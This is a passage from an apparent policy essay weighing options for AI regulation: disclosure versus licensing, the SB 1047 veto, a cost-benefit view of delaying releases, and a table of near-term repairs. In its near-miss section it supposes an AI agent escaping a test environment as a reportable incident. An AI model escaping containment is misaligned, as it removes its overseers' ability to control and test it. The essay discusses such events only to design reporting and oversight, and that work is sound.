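Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Many people think that requiring companies to publish their safety plans is enough for now. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to that controversy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks.

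Supporters of disclosure can argue that nobody knows how to measure the main dangers, so a government that sets standards now could make every company make the same mistake. International capital rules had a similar effect on banks. Disclosure lets companies try different methods and gives legislators a record of which ones failed.

Stronger powers could also entrench the biggest companies. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the revenue thresholds in state laws spare them the cost. A licensing system might be worse for newcomers, because a company with no approved model would have no income while it waited for approval.

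Delaying a model also has a cost, and much of the argument over licensing is about how large a reduction in risk would justify it. Suppose that holding back a model for three months costs the public $10 billion in lost medical research and other benefits. If the worst plausible disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks AI could kill most of humanity would put the harm far higher and accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

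A government could also abuse a power to block models, for example to punish a company that had criticised it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The terms of the existing federal review scheme are confidential, which is not encouraging.

A company can disclose only the problems it has found. Anthropic could not have disclosed its missing filters in February 2026, because it didn't know about them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now argues that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

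The need for better evidence is a strong reason to delay legislating detailed standards, but a weak reason to delay inspection, because inspection gives officials the access they need to collect that evidence.

### Which repairs could come first?

The easiest fix would be to require companies to report near misses. California's law could count an AI agent's escape from a test environment as an incident even if nobody was hurt. American aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Companies might still under-report, so an inspector would need to check the reports against the companies' internal records.

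States and companies could make some of these changes without Congress, but a federal law may take longer. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

| Repair | Condition it addresses | Could it start within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of near misses | Feedback from precursor events | Yes |
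| Evaluators inside companies | Regulator with access, independent voice | Yes, and Anthropic has begun |
| Auditors that the company doesn't choose | Independent voice | Yes, to check whether companies follow their frameworks |
| Safety cases for information only | Competent regulator | Yes |
| Rules for settled practices | Accepted good practice | Yes, for measures such as filters and logs |
| Liability for harm to third parties | Motive to act | Yes, if a legislature acts quickly |
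| Safety cases as a condition of release | Competent regulator | Only where developers can show that a model is too weak to do serious harm |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Motive to act | No, because nobody can measure the growth precisely enough |

A power to block models could also start within a year. An official could confidently use it against a company that refused to admit inspectors or had switched off its filters, but it would be much harder to use when the company and the regulator disagreed about ambiguous test results. Legislators would have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt in those cases. The early gene-splicing rules gave it to the public, while the SEC gave it to the banks.
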